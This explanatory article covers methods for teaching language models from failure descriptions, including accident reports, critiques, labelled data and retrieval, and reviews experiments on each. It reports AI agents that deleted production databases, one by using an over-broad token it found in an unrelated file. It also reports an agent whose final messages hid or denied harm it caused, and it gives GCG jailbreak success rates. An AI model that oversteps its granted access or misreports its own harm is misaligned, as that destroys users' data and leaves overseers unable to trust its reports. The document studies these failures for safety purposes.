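# Training methods that use failure descriptions: negative examples, critique data and retrieval

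## What are failure descriptions, and how can they reach a model?

A failure description is a text about something that went wrong, such as an accident report, a post-mortem after an outage, or a reviewer's critique of a bad answer. People write these texts mostly to keep others from repeating the mistake. Large language models learn from text, so developers can give failure descriptions to a model in the hope that it will make the mistake less often. They can do this at several points during training or after it, and the methods differ enough that success with one is weak evidence that another will work.

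Much of the recent interest comes from AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can run commands, edit files or send messages. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted an application's production database (the live one, with real data) during a declared freeze on changes. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) discusses this case and two later ones. In February 2026, an agent migrating infrastructure for the online community DataTalks.Club destroyed the production database and its automated snapshots. In April, an agent at the software company PocketOS hit a credential mismatch while working on a staging system, a copy used for testing. It found an access token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file and deleted the volume that held the production database. All three owners recovered their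 data through a layer that the agent could not reach. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) now holds 487 records of agent failures, including both real losses and exploits that researchers demonstrated without harming any customers.

### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In an example from the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, the city name "Leiden" becomes two tokens, "Lei" and "den". At each position the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the token that really does come next gets a higher one. The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss, given here in the standard form that *Multi-Token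 Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_i$ are the tokens so far, $x_{i+1}$ is the token that follows them in the training text, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N$ for the number of positions. A position adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

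Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, rewrote this objective as a reward scheme. The token that comes next in the text gets a reward, which is larger the less probable the model had made that token. Every other token gets zero reward and loses probability only because the probabilities must add up to one. So the scheme has no penalty for a dangerous token, and the reward is the same whether the writer was recommending a command or warning against it.

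Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest, trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Midtraining is a shorter stage of next-token prediction on selected text, often mathematics, code and instructions mixed with general material. The term has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, and they use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's or models' preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as code that compiles.

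The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, gives figures of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining. Post-training used 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). A thousand accident reports of a thousand tokens each would make up about one part in 5.9 million of the pretraining text, but one part in 45,000 of the post-training data. This difference suggests why the choice of stage matters, although share of the data is not the same as influence.

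After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its input changes. The input includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of files and the results that tools return. Examples in the input can steer the model's answer without changing any weights. This effect, which van Duijn and colleagues discuss, is usually called in-context learning.

### Describing a failure and demonstrating one

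A failure demonstration is the bad output or action itself, such as a harmful reply or the log of a failed run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, including the prompts, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its final actions. An incident report is an account that a person or another model writes afterwards, including causes and consequences. Public collections consist almost entirely of reports. They draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that these collections lack activity logs.

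The two kinds of text can teach a human reader the same lesson but train a model quite differently. Suppose a programming tutorial prints insecure code under the heading "do not use". A student reads the heading and avoids the code. Under the next-token loss, each token of the insecure code is a target like any other, so the model lowers its loss by getting better at producing that code. It might learn to produce the code only after such a heading, since its predictions depend on the preceding text. But the loss does not require the model to limit the code to that context, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

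In a small experiment reported in *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on different mixtures of material. Each copy was then asked for ordinary functions, such as database queries, that a programmer could write safely or unsafely. Without fine-tuning, the model wrote the vulnerable patterns in 16.7% of its outputs. After training on vulnerable code presented as correct, it did so in 83.3%. Training on the same kind of code wrapped in explicit warnings gave a statistically indistinguishable rate of 76.7%, and every one of those outputs also reproduced the warning label, because the model had learned the label and the code as a single pattern.

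A further copy was trained only on prose about the vulnerabilities, with no code to imitate, and its rate was 33.3%. This condition, the closest to a pure failure description, did far less damage than the demonstrations but did not help either. All the rates are whole multiples of one thirtieth, which is consistent with thirty outputs per condition. If so, the gap between prose and no training is five outputs, so the numbers deserve some caution. The experiment also covers only one kind of task and a model far smaller than those that companies deploy.

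Something similar happens with factual claims. *Believe It or Not*, a 2025 study of how deeply models believe implanted facts, trained models on invented documents, each with a notice at the top that its content was false. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. The study measured belief, as revealed by the models' answers, and not conduct.

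### One post-mortem, six routes

The following post-mortem is invented, and later sections return to it.

> A developer asked a coding agent to clear the test database. The agent connected with the credentials in the project's configuration file and deleted every table. The test and production databases shared those credentials, and the address in the file pointed to production. The company lost nine hours of customer orders; an overnight backup held the rest. The agent was required to read the name of the connected database before deleting anything, but it skipped that check. The test database now has its own credentials, which do not open the production database.

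This is a description. A demonstration of the same failure would be the log of the run, with the developer's request, the command that opened the connection, the commands that deleted the tables, and perhaps a closing message saying that the test database was now clean. The log might not show that anything went wrong.

A developer who wants a model to benefit from the post-mortem has at least six ways to use it.

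| Route | What the model gets | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain document | The post-mortem as it stands, among other training text | Weights |
| Labelled document | The post-mortem or the log, with a marker such as "unsafe" in front | Weights |
| Penalised output | The deletion commands, with a training penalty (the unlikelihood loss) that lowers their probability | Weights |
| Preference pair | The developer's request with two responses: immediate deletion, marked worse, and a check of the database's name, marked better | Weights |
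| Critique | The agent's commands, followed by "You did not check which database you were connected to" | Weights if the model trains on it; only the input if the model reads it and tries again |
| Retrieved case | The post-mortem, which a search places in front of an agent that is about to clear a database | Input only |

Two of these routes, the penalty and the preference pair, don't directly use the report's prose. Someone has to extract the bad action from the report or find it in a log, and the preference pair also requires a better action. The training signal then leaves out the explanation of why the deletion was wrong (the shared credentials, the skipped check), unless the better action happens to reflect it.

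A change to the weights is present wherever the model is used, and it can help or harm responses to requests that have nothing to do with databases. Undoing it takes more training or a return to an earlier copy of the model. Text added to the input affects the model only while it is there. An operator can add a case for retrieval on the afternoon of the accident and delete it the next day, but the case doesn't help an agent whose search fails to find it.

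### What the experiments measure

Researchers have judged these methods by different measures, and a good result on one may not carry over to the others. Four of these measures recur in the following sections.

The harmful output rate is the share of a model's responses that contain harmful text, such as abuse, instructions for a crime or insecure code. The harmful action rate is the share of an agent's runs in which it takes at least one harmful action, such as deleting the wrong database. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a safe request or action. Task success is the share of tasks in which the model achieves what the user wanted.

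A model that rarely produces harmful text can still often take harmful actions. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects and judged the commands each agent ran and the state in which it left the project. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had complied with only 0.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test of harmful output. It had the best safety record of the 13 in the software projects, but it still caused or recommended harm in 54.7% of runs, excluding those in which it failed at the task or refused without need. Over all runs, the rate works out at about 47%. The researchers built every task around a hazard, so these rates don't estimate how often the model does harm in everyday use.

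Their observation that resetting a database can be routine during development and catastrophic in production applies directly to the invented post-mortem. The command may be the same in both places, so judging whether it is harmful requires knowing the context as well as the command's text. A method that only makes a model less likely to write deletion commands will prevent some accidents but also hinder people who need to clear a test database.

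A model that refuses everything has a harmful action rate of zero, so a benchmark must also measure useful work to detect over-refusal. Yet 60% of the core set of agent benchmarks covered in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) record only unsafe behaviour. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, counts a refusal as justified if a policy, a missing approval or a hazard warrants it, and as over-refusal otherwise. An agent can also stop and ask. If the agent in the post-mortem had noticed the production address and asked the developer whether to go on, *BARC-Bench* (2026) would class the run as a deferral, which is neither a completed task nor an unsafe action. That benchmark gives each agent five attempts at a task and reports how often all five are free of violations. An agent that is safe in 90% of independent attempts would get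 through all five only 59% of the time.

None of these rates measures the size of the loss. Kaya and colleagues ran small open models on nine database systems with default settings and checked whether protected records stayed lost after an attempt at recovery. On Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, no records stayed lost in any of 432 trials. On MySQL and SQLite, records stayed lost in 15% of trials, although in more than half of all trials with a loss, across the nine systems, only a backup copy was lost. Two agents with the same harmful action rate can therefore cause very different losses, for reasons that no training method affects.

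## What must be done to an accident report before a model can use it?

People who write accident reports know the outcome, and they write for readers who want to know what caused it. A model will have to choose an action before any mistake has happened, so a report needs considerable editing to present the situation as it stood at that point.

Engineers at Meta encountered this problem while building Diviner, an agent that investigates outages in the company's infrastructure. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Diviner* that incident reports are "not ready-to-use memory" because they mix what responders could see during an outage with later diagnoses and repairs. An agent that reads the whole report may find the answer in it, or favour the old cause when the new outage has a different one.

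Reports also leave a lot out. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, the sources behind 390 of the 487 records give no information on whether a safeguard worked, and the agent's level of tool access is unknown for all 487. Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator looking for a cause has to consider how developers built the system, what it encountered in use and where its reasoning went wrong. That requires system documentation and details of the tools, as well as the activity logs that public collections lack.

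### Choosing the reports

Most projects keep only a small part of what they collect. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) started from more than 80,000 workplace accident reports from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and Chemical Safety Board (CSB). Its questions combine pictures with text, so it kept only reports with informative figures and enough text around them, and ended up with 13,114 questions. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) collected 343 public post-mortems of computer outages, removed the duplicates, and used a language model to pick the 90 with a clear account of the system, the failure and its timeline. Both filters select for well-documented accidents, which may not be the common or costly ones.

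Some hazards are rarely reported. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAT*, built a store of 350 "risk memories" to test video-generating models, which developers increasingly use to simulate the results of a robot's actions. Only 42 of the 350 came from incident reports. The researchers created the other 308 from safety standards and guidance by rewriting rules as cases in which a robot breaks them. For example, a rule against putting water on burning magnesium can become a case in which a robot does so. Such cases fill gaps, but they describe accidents that the writers of a standard feared, and the researchers don't count them as observed accidents.

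For AI agents, the way people collect incidents has an even greater effect on what the collection contains. The registry's curator gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of sources, such as vulnerability advisories, court records and the press. Merging duplicates left 487 records, which fall into four groups.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with harm to a real party |
|---|---|---|
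| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. The 24% can't be used as the chance that a deployed agent does harm, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. The share depends mostly on how many security researchers publish their findings. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm, and excluding the ten largest sources raises the share to 40%. The search was also in English, and the news seldom reports safeguards that worked.

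The mix also matters for training, because a developer who used the whole registry would mostly be showing the model weaknesses that researchers had found. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) assembled a separate catalogue in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They found an attacker in 88 of 89 demonstrations on shipped products, but in only 10 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm. In the other 62, as in the invented database post-mortem, the agent was doing what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard.

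### Taking out hindsight

Hindsight can appear in a report's facts or in its tone. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on biased wording in news, defines hindsight bias as presenting a known outcome as if it had been obvious beforehand, and lists "they should have known" among typical phrases. Its example of acceptable writing describes how analysts disagreed at the time, then adds that the critics turned out to be right.

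The best evidence that this affects models comes from experiments outside accident reporting, in which a model writes training examples while it can see the right answer. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave a model patients' case histories with the confirmed diagnoses and had it write out the reasoning from history to diagnosis. They trained a smaller model on this reasoning and tested it on new patients without giving it the diagnosis. In 33.9% of cases, the smaller model still wrote that the "ground truth" was some disease, a phrase it had learned from the first model's text, and 89.1% of those statements named the wrong disease. Deleting such phrases from the training text reduced these statements to 3 of 2,000 cases and raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%.

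Deleting phrases may not be enough, though. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had the open model Qwen3-8B solve 935 maths problems both without the answer and with the answer in view and a request to reach it. They kept only correct solutions and trained one copy of the model on each set. On a standard maths test, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the other scored 78.9%. Solutions written towards a known answer tended to state it early and then justify it, and the copy trained on them learned to do the same. An instruction to derive the solution first cut the loss from 16.2 points to 4.3, and more neutral instructions cut it to about one, with the answer still in view. So nearly all of the loss came from arguing towards the answer rather than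 from seeing it. A writer who explains an accident from its known outcome is doing much the same thing, although post-mortems aren't maths problems.

Not every experiment found a problem. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), mentions of the hidden information became more common during training but not in the trained model's output at test time, and penalising them made no difference to performance. But the detector looked for words such as "hint" and "secret", so it would have missed a model that reasoned backwards from the hidden information without using such words. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related training methods, offers a sensible rule of thumb that information is riskier to train with the more it presupposes the solution.

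The simplest remedy is a time cut-off. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on faults in heavy-vehicle software, freezes the code just before the fix and hides all later history. When Meta's engineers replay an old incident to test Diviner, they withhold the post-mortem and use a version of the case collection from before the incident. The second precaution is easy to forget. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) found that letting a search system learn from just ten later queries raised its measured recall by 0.65 to 1.36 points, provided that related queries arrived close together.

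A strict cut-off also discards what investigators learned, and two projects try to keep some of it. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) uses a post-mortem of each takeover deal only to pick out the facts that deserved attention, and requires every claim in the training text to be based on information from before the forecast date. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) has an auditor reject any proposed lesson that reveals a later outcome or depends on something nobody could have observed at the time.

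In the invented post-mortem, the cut-off falls just before the agent deletes the first table. The sentence about the nine hours of lost orders must be removed. So must the last sentence, since a reader who learns that the test database now has its own credentials can guess what was wrong with the old ones. The third sentence is harder to edit because the address was in a file the agent could read, but "pointed to production" is a finding of the investigation and reveals what went wrong. The agent may have been unable to see that the two databases shared credentials. The words "but it skipped that check" must also be removed, while the rule about the check stays because it applied before the accident.

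### Telling it from the actor's side

What remains is still in the third person, and an agent at work never meets its own situation in that form. Other fields have the same trouble: *The Case for Negative Data* (2025), a driving study, has a language model rewrite crash narratives about "V1" and "V2" from one driver's viewpoint. The invented case might become:

> A developer has asked you to clear the test database. You have connected using the address and credentials in the project's configuration file. Your rules require you to read the name of the connected database before deleting anything. You have not deleted anything yet.

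Even this text reflects some hindsight, because the agent probably had many rules and the text mentions only the one that mattered. That is acceptable in a lesson, but a test would have to include the other rules, since mentioning only the relevant one gives the model a hint.

Pictures in accident reports needed a similar distinction. A photograph may show a technician beside a stopped machine, but a reader learns only from the text that nobody had cut the power. Zhu and colleagues therefore labelled each piece of evidence as visible in the figure, visible but in need of explanation, or available only from the report, so that no question could present the investigators' findings as visible in the picture.

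Whoever rewrites a report must also decide how to fill its gaps. For SLS-Bench, which tests whether agents can summarise outages from system logs, a language model inferred plausible components and log messages that the post-mortems lacked. Wang and colleagues filled gaps with neutral defaults, marked them as such, and rejected any reconstruction that added a rule, a prohibition, pressure or a hint. These choices can change the lesson. For example, the invented post-mortem doesn't give the address in the configuration file. The agent looks careless if an editor fills in "orders-production", whereas "db-7" makes the accident look almost unavoidable.

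### Splitting the report into fields

A report stored as a single block of text is hard to search, and it is hard to separate the outcome from the situation. ICAT's records therefore have four fields: how the accident starts, its consequence, how to prevent it, and the source. Diviner turns each outage into a "failure signature", a compact record of the scope, symptoms, relevant change, causal mechanism, distinguishing evidence and mitigation. It then indexes the incident's context, symptoms, cause and mitigation separately, so a search by symptoms can find past outages that looked similar even if their causes differed. The agent may take a hypothesis or a diagnostic check from an old case, but only evidence from the current outage can support a conclusion.

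Splitting accident reports into separate fields helps a search find relevant cases. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis*, split 13,329 reports from South Korea's maritime safety tribunal into a summary, the causes and the tribunal's disposition. With each report as a single block, a search found 18% of the relevant cases it could have found. With separate fields it found 50%, and with keyword matching added, 55%. The researchers had no expert judgements of relevance, so they computed relevance mainly from shared keywords and accident types. Giving a model past reports barely improved its diagnosis. It named the right main category of cause in 77.1% of cases without them and 77.4% with them.

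For the invented post-mortem, a record along these lines would be:

| Field | Content | Could the agent know it before the first deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A developer wants the test database cleared. The agent has connected with the address and credentials in the configuration file. A rule requires it to read the database's name before deleting. | Yes |
| Action | The agent deletes every table without reading the name. | This is the choice it faces |
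| Mechanism | The address leads to production, and the test credentials work there too. | Only by checking |
| Outcome | The company loses nine hours of customer orders. A backup holds the rest. | No |
| Prevention | Read the name first. Give the test database credentials that do not open production. | The check, yes; the new credentials came later |

A developer can show the model only the first field to test what it does, or the whole record to teach it. The outcome is removed from the situation but stays in the record. Wang and colleagues took the reconstructed incidents where their models had failed most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of sessions, and attached short notes to the tool outputs. When the note stated only the hazard, harm occurred in 58% to 82% of sessions. When it also stated the consequence, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other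 four models. These notes described a hazard the agent was facing at the time, which is an easier case than a record of someone else's accident.

### Checking the record

A well-organized record can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could access, such as the company's own post-mortem. They corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name, and found two that the sources contradicted. One of the two came from a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

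When a language model rewrites a report, its additions also need checking. In SLS-Bench, a second model compares each reconstruction of an incident with the source report, and the first model revises it until it passes several times in a row. The repeats are necessary because versions that passed once often failed the next check. ICAT rejects any field that its source doesn't support. Giving a model the checked records as it wrote new test cases raised the average support score for its claims from 0.56 to 0.69 out of 1 and cut the share of infeasible cases from 26% to 14%. Three safety experts then audited 300 of the finished cases and found that 83.7% met every criterion.

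Training on carefully prepared reports can make a model much better at answering written questions about accidents. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on about 8,800 of their questions. Its accuracy on 1,000 held-out multiple-choice questions rose from 37.4% to 75.1% when it trained on answers alone, and to 89.0% when it also trained on written reasoning, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.7%. Multiple-choice results don't show how a model would act. They would also be a poor way to detect damage from backward reasoning, since Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests.

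The most demanding check is to try to make the accident happen again. ROGUE-AI, the system that Wang and colleagues built, treats a report as a claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in it, the agent's action and the resulting harm. It builds the environment twice, once with the hazard and once without, and lets a model work in both. The measure is the difference between two harm rates for the same model:

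$$\text{effect of the hazard} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard put in}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard taken out})$$

The experimenters set the hazard and keep everything else the same, so a clear difference in the model's behavior suggests that the hazard is a cause. In the invented case, the address in the configuration file would point to the production database in one copy of the project and to a real test database in the other. If the model destroys customer orders only in the first copy, the post-mortem is probably right about the cause.

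The researchers made 108 such replications of 96 public incidents. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions without it. The researchers report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but they count a replication as a success if any model caused harm even once. The five current models did so in 57 of the 108, and in 32 the difference from the control was statistically significant. Only older or weaker models caused harm in another 23, so some of these reports describe mistakes that current models may no longer make. The remaining 16 successes came after the researchers revised the reconstruction, for instance by allowing more turns or restoring a product detail.

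Public reports seldom give the model and its version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the software around the model, the earlier conversation, or the tool output that came just before the harmful action. Twelve replications never produced the harm, and for seven of them the report gave the destructive command but little of the session that led to it. A second model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions, and the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated for only 6 of them. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for the missing log, because the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

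The invented post-mortem has the same gaps. It doesn't show what appeared on the agent's screen after it connected. If the production database's name was there, the lesson is to read what the tool returns; otherwise, it is to run a command that displays the name. Only the session log could show which lesson belongs in the record.

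## Does harmful text in pretraining help or hurt, and does labelling it matter?

The plain document route takes the least work of the six, because a developer just leaves the text in the pretraining data, with or without a label, and trains as usual. Most experiments on this route used other kinds of harmful text than accident reports, mainly insults, threats and instructions for crimes. They are still the main evidence on whether training on harmful text helps a model, and their results conflict.

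The argument for filtering out harmful text is that the next-token loss trains a model to imitate its data, so a model that has never seen an insult should be less likely to write one. The argument for keeping some harmful text is that few people use a model straight out of pretraining. Post-training has to teach the model what to avoid, which may be easier if the model already represents harm clearly. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because supporters of filtering tend to look at the base model (the model as pretraining leaves it), while supporters of exposure tend to look at the finished assistant.

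### Where filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the strongest result for filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents with terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that biology but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing material. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

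That filter limited what the models knew, but they could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the input. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that complete filtering guarantees that the weights hold no information about the excluded sample, but does not determine how the model will learn such material later.

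An agent that deletes the wrong database uses commands found in every database manual, and a model that had never seen them would be of little use to a developer. The invented post-mortem therefore contains nothing obvious for this kind of filtering to remove.

There is some evidence that filtering pretraining data can change a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences clearly reduced the trained model's bias and slightly hurt its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content was responsible for the difference in bias. Using a larger model to rewrite the toxic sentences instead reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because that model introduced its own biases. These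 were base models, though, with no further training to reduce bias.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of exposure to harmful text. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, a shortage of clean text can't explain any of the differences between the copies. The researchers trained two copies on each mixture, from different random starting points.

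Their hypothesis is about how a model stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

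A feature's entanglement is 0 when its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it coincides with another direction or its opposite. In a toy model with twelve features and four dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. Toxicity is a rare feature of clean web text. If its direction overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, pushing the model away from toxicity will disturb those concepts too, and adding toxic text to the training data should reduce the damage.

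To test whether this held in the real models, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether a text is toxic. They trained one for each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but the number of highly accurate heads, which are the ones steering uses, also grew.

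Steering changes a model's activations while it writes. At each token, the researchers shifted the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction by a weak, medium or strong amount. They scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two standard test sets, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts. They also measured next-token loss on ordinary web text to see how much the steering reduced general ability.

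| Model | Steering | Toxicity on Toxigen (0–100) | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (0–100) | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
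| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan text made the base model more toxic but made steering more effective at reducing toxicity. The researchers attribute both effects to the same training. The next-token loss taught the model to continue text as 4chan's users would, so it produced toxic language more often without steering. The same text also gave the model a sharper representation of toxicity, so steering away from toxicity removed more of the toxic language.

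The results only partly support this account. On Toxigen, the 4chan model had a large advantage. It did better with weak steering than the clean model did with strong steering, and at a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears when the two models are compared at similar loss, where the clean model scored 13.3 (loss 2.88) and the 4chan model 14.3 (loss 2.85). Medium and strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss more than the clean model's, although steering along a less entangled direction should raise loss less.

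Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan data in the mixture rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues call 25% exaggerated and don't recommend it. They included it to be sure of finding the best proportion, which they expect to differ for other models.

The researchers also tried ordinary post-training, because steering is not a common way to finish a model. After preference training, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0. After fine-tuning on example answers alone, the gap was only about two points. The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, GCG succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against either model. With strong steering, it succeeded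 on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests why exposure would help with toxicity when complete ignorance helped with biology. Removing individual tokens about a subject such as medicine made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on that subject, while removing whole documents made the model harder to control. After token-level removal, the model only has to distinguish tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences, and the model needs examples to learn how the words are being used.

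The commands in an accident are more like the words in an insult than the names of viruses, because they also have ordinary uses. The deletion command in the invented post-mortem is routine in a test database, so a model can't learn to avoid the accident by treating the command as unfamiliar.

### Conditional training

Exposure leaves the base model with bad habits that later training must suppress. Labels are an attempt to avoid this by keeping the harmful text while marking it as harmful. In conditional training, a scoring program $R$ rates each sentence or line of code $x^i$. The developer puts a "good" marker in front of it if the rating reaches a threshold $t$, and a "bad" marker if it does not. Training then maximises

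$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log P_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n), \qquad c^i = \begin{cases}\text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \geq t\\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training is ordinary next-token prediction on text with "good" and "bad" markers. The model still learns to produce the bad sentences, but it learns to do so after a "bad" marker. When using the model, the developer starts the output with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

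The standard comparison is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which trained 124-million-parameter models, tiny compared with today's, on 3.32 billion tokens each. It compared plain pretraining with five alternatives on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide.

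| Alternative | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result compared with plain pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | A "bad" marker goes in front | Best overall trade-off between bad output and ability |
| Filtering | The document is left out | Best or second-best at reducing bad output; largest loss of ability on personal information and code style |
| Unlikelihood loss | Training lowers the probability of its tokens | Much less toxicity, but little change on the other two tasks |
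| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in training | Slight reduction in bad output; clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores below the model's own estimate | Much the same |

For toxicity, the researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaged a classifier's estimated probability that each was toxic. The average was 0.0141 after plain pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, where it was still falling when training ended. The conditionally trained model did slightly better than the plain one on a reading test, while the model trained with the unlikelihood loss on toxic text did very badly. Conditional training had a smaller advantage for code. Filtering was the only alternative that matched plain pretraining on a test of writing working programs, and it also produced the fewest style errors.

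The ranking of the methods changed somewhat under attack. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out bad text, learning from the prompts that had worked. The unlikelihood loss was by far the most robust method against toxicity but the least robust on personal information. Conditional training and filtering were robust on both. But the attacks kept getting more effective against every model, with no sign of levelling off after ten rounds.

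Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labelling could be left until after pretraining. They trained models in the standard way on half or nine-tenths of the data, then used the alternative methods on the rest. None of these models caught up with conditional training from the start. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback in only the last tenth. The late-labelled model was as vulnerable after one round of attack as the early-labelled one was after ten. Even a tenth of the data is much more than developers usually use for fine-tuning, so the test favoured the late approach.

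A label helps a developer get good text only if the developer asks for it with a marker in the request. This may explain why these markers succeeded, while the warnings around insecure code in Enkhbayar's experiment barely reduced how often the model wrote such code. The requests in that experiment contained no marker asking for safe code.

Some later work does not use labels. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with untreated models. A smaller model can make the estimates.

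### Rewriting the harmful text

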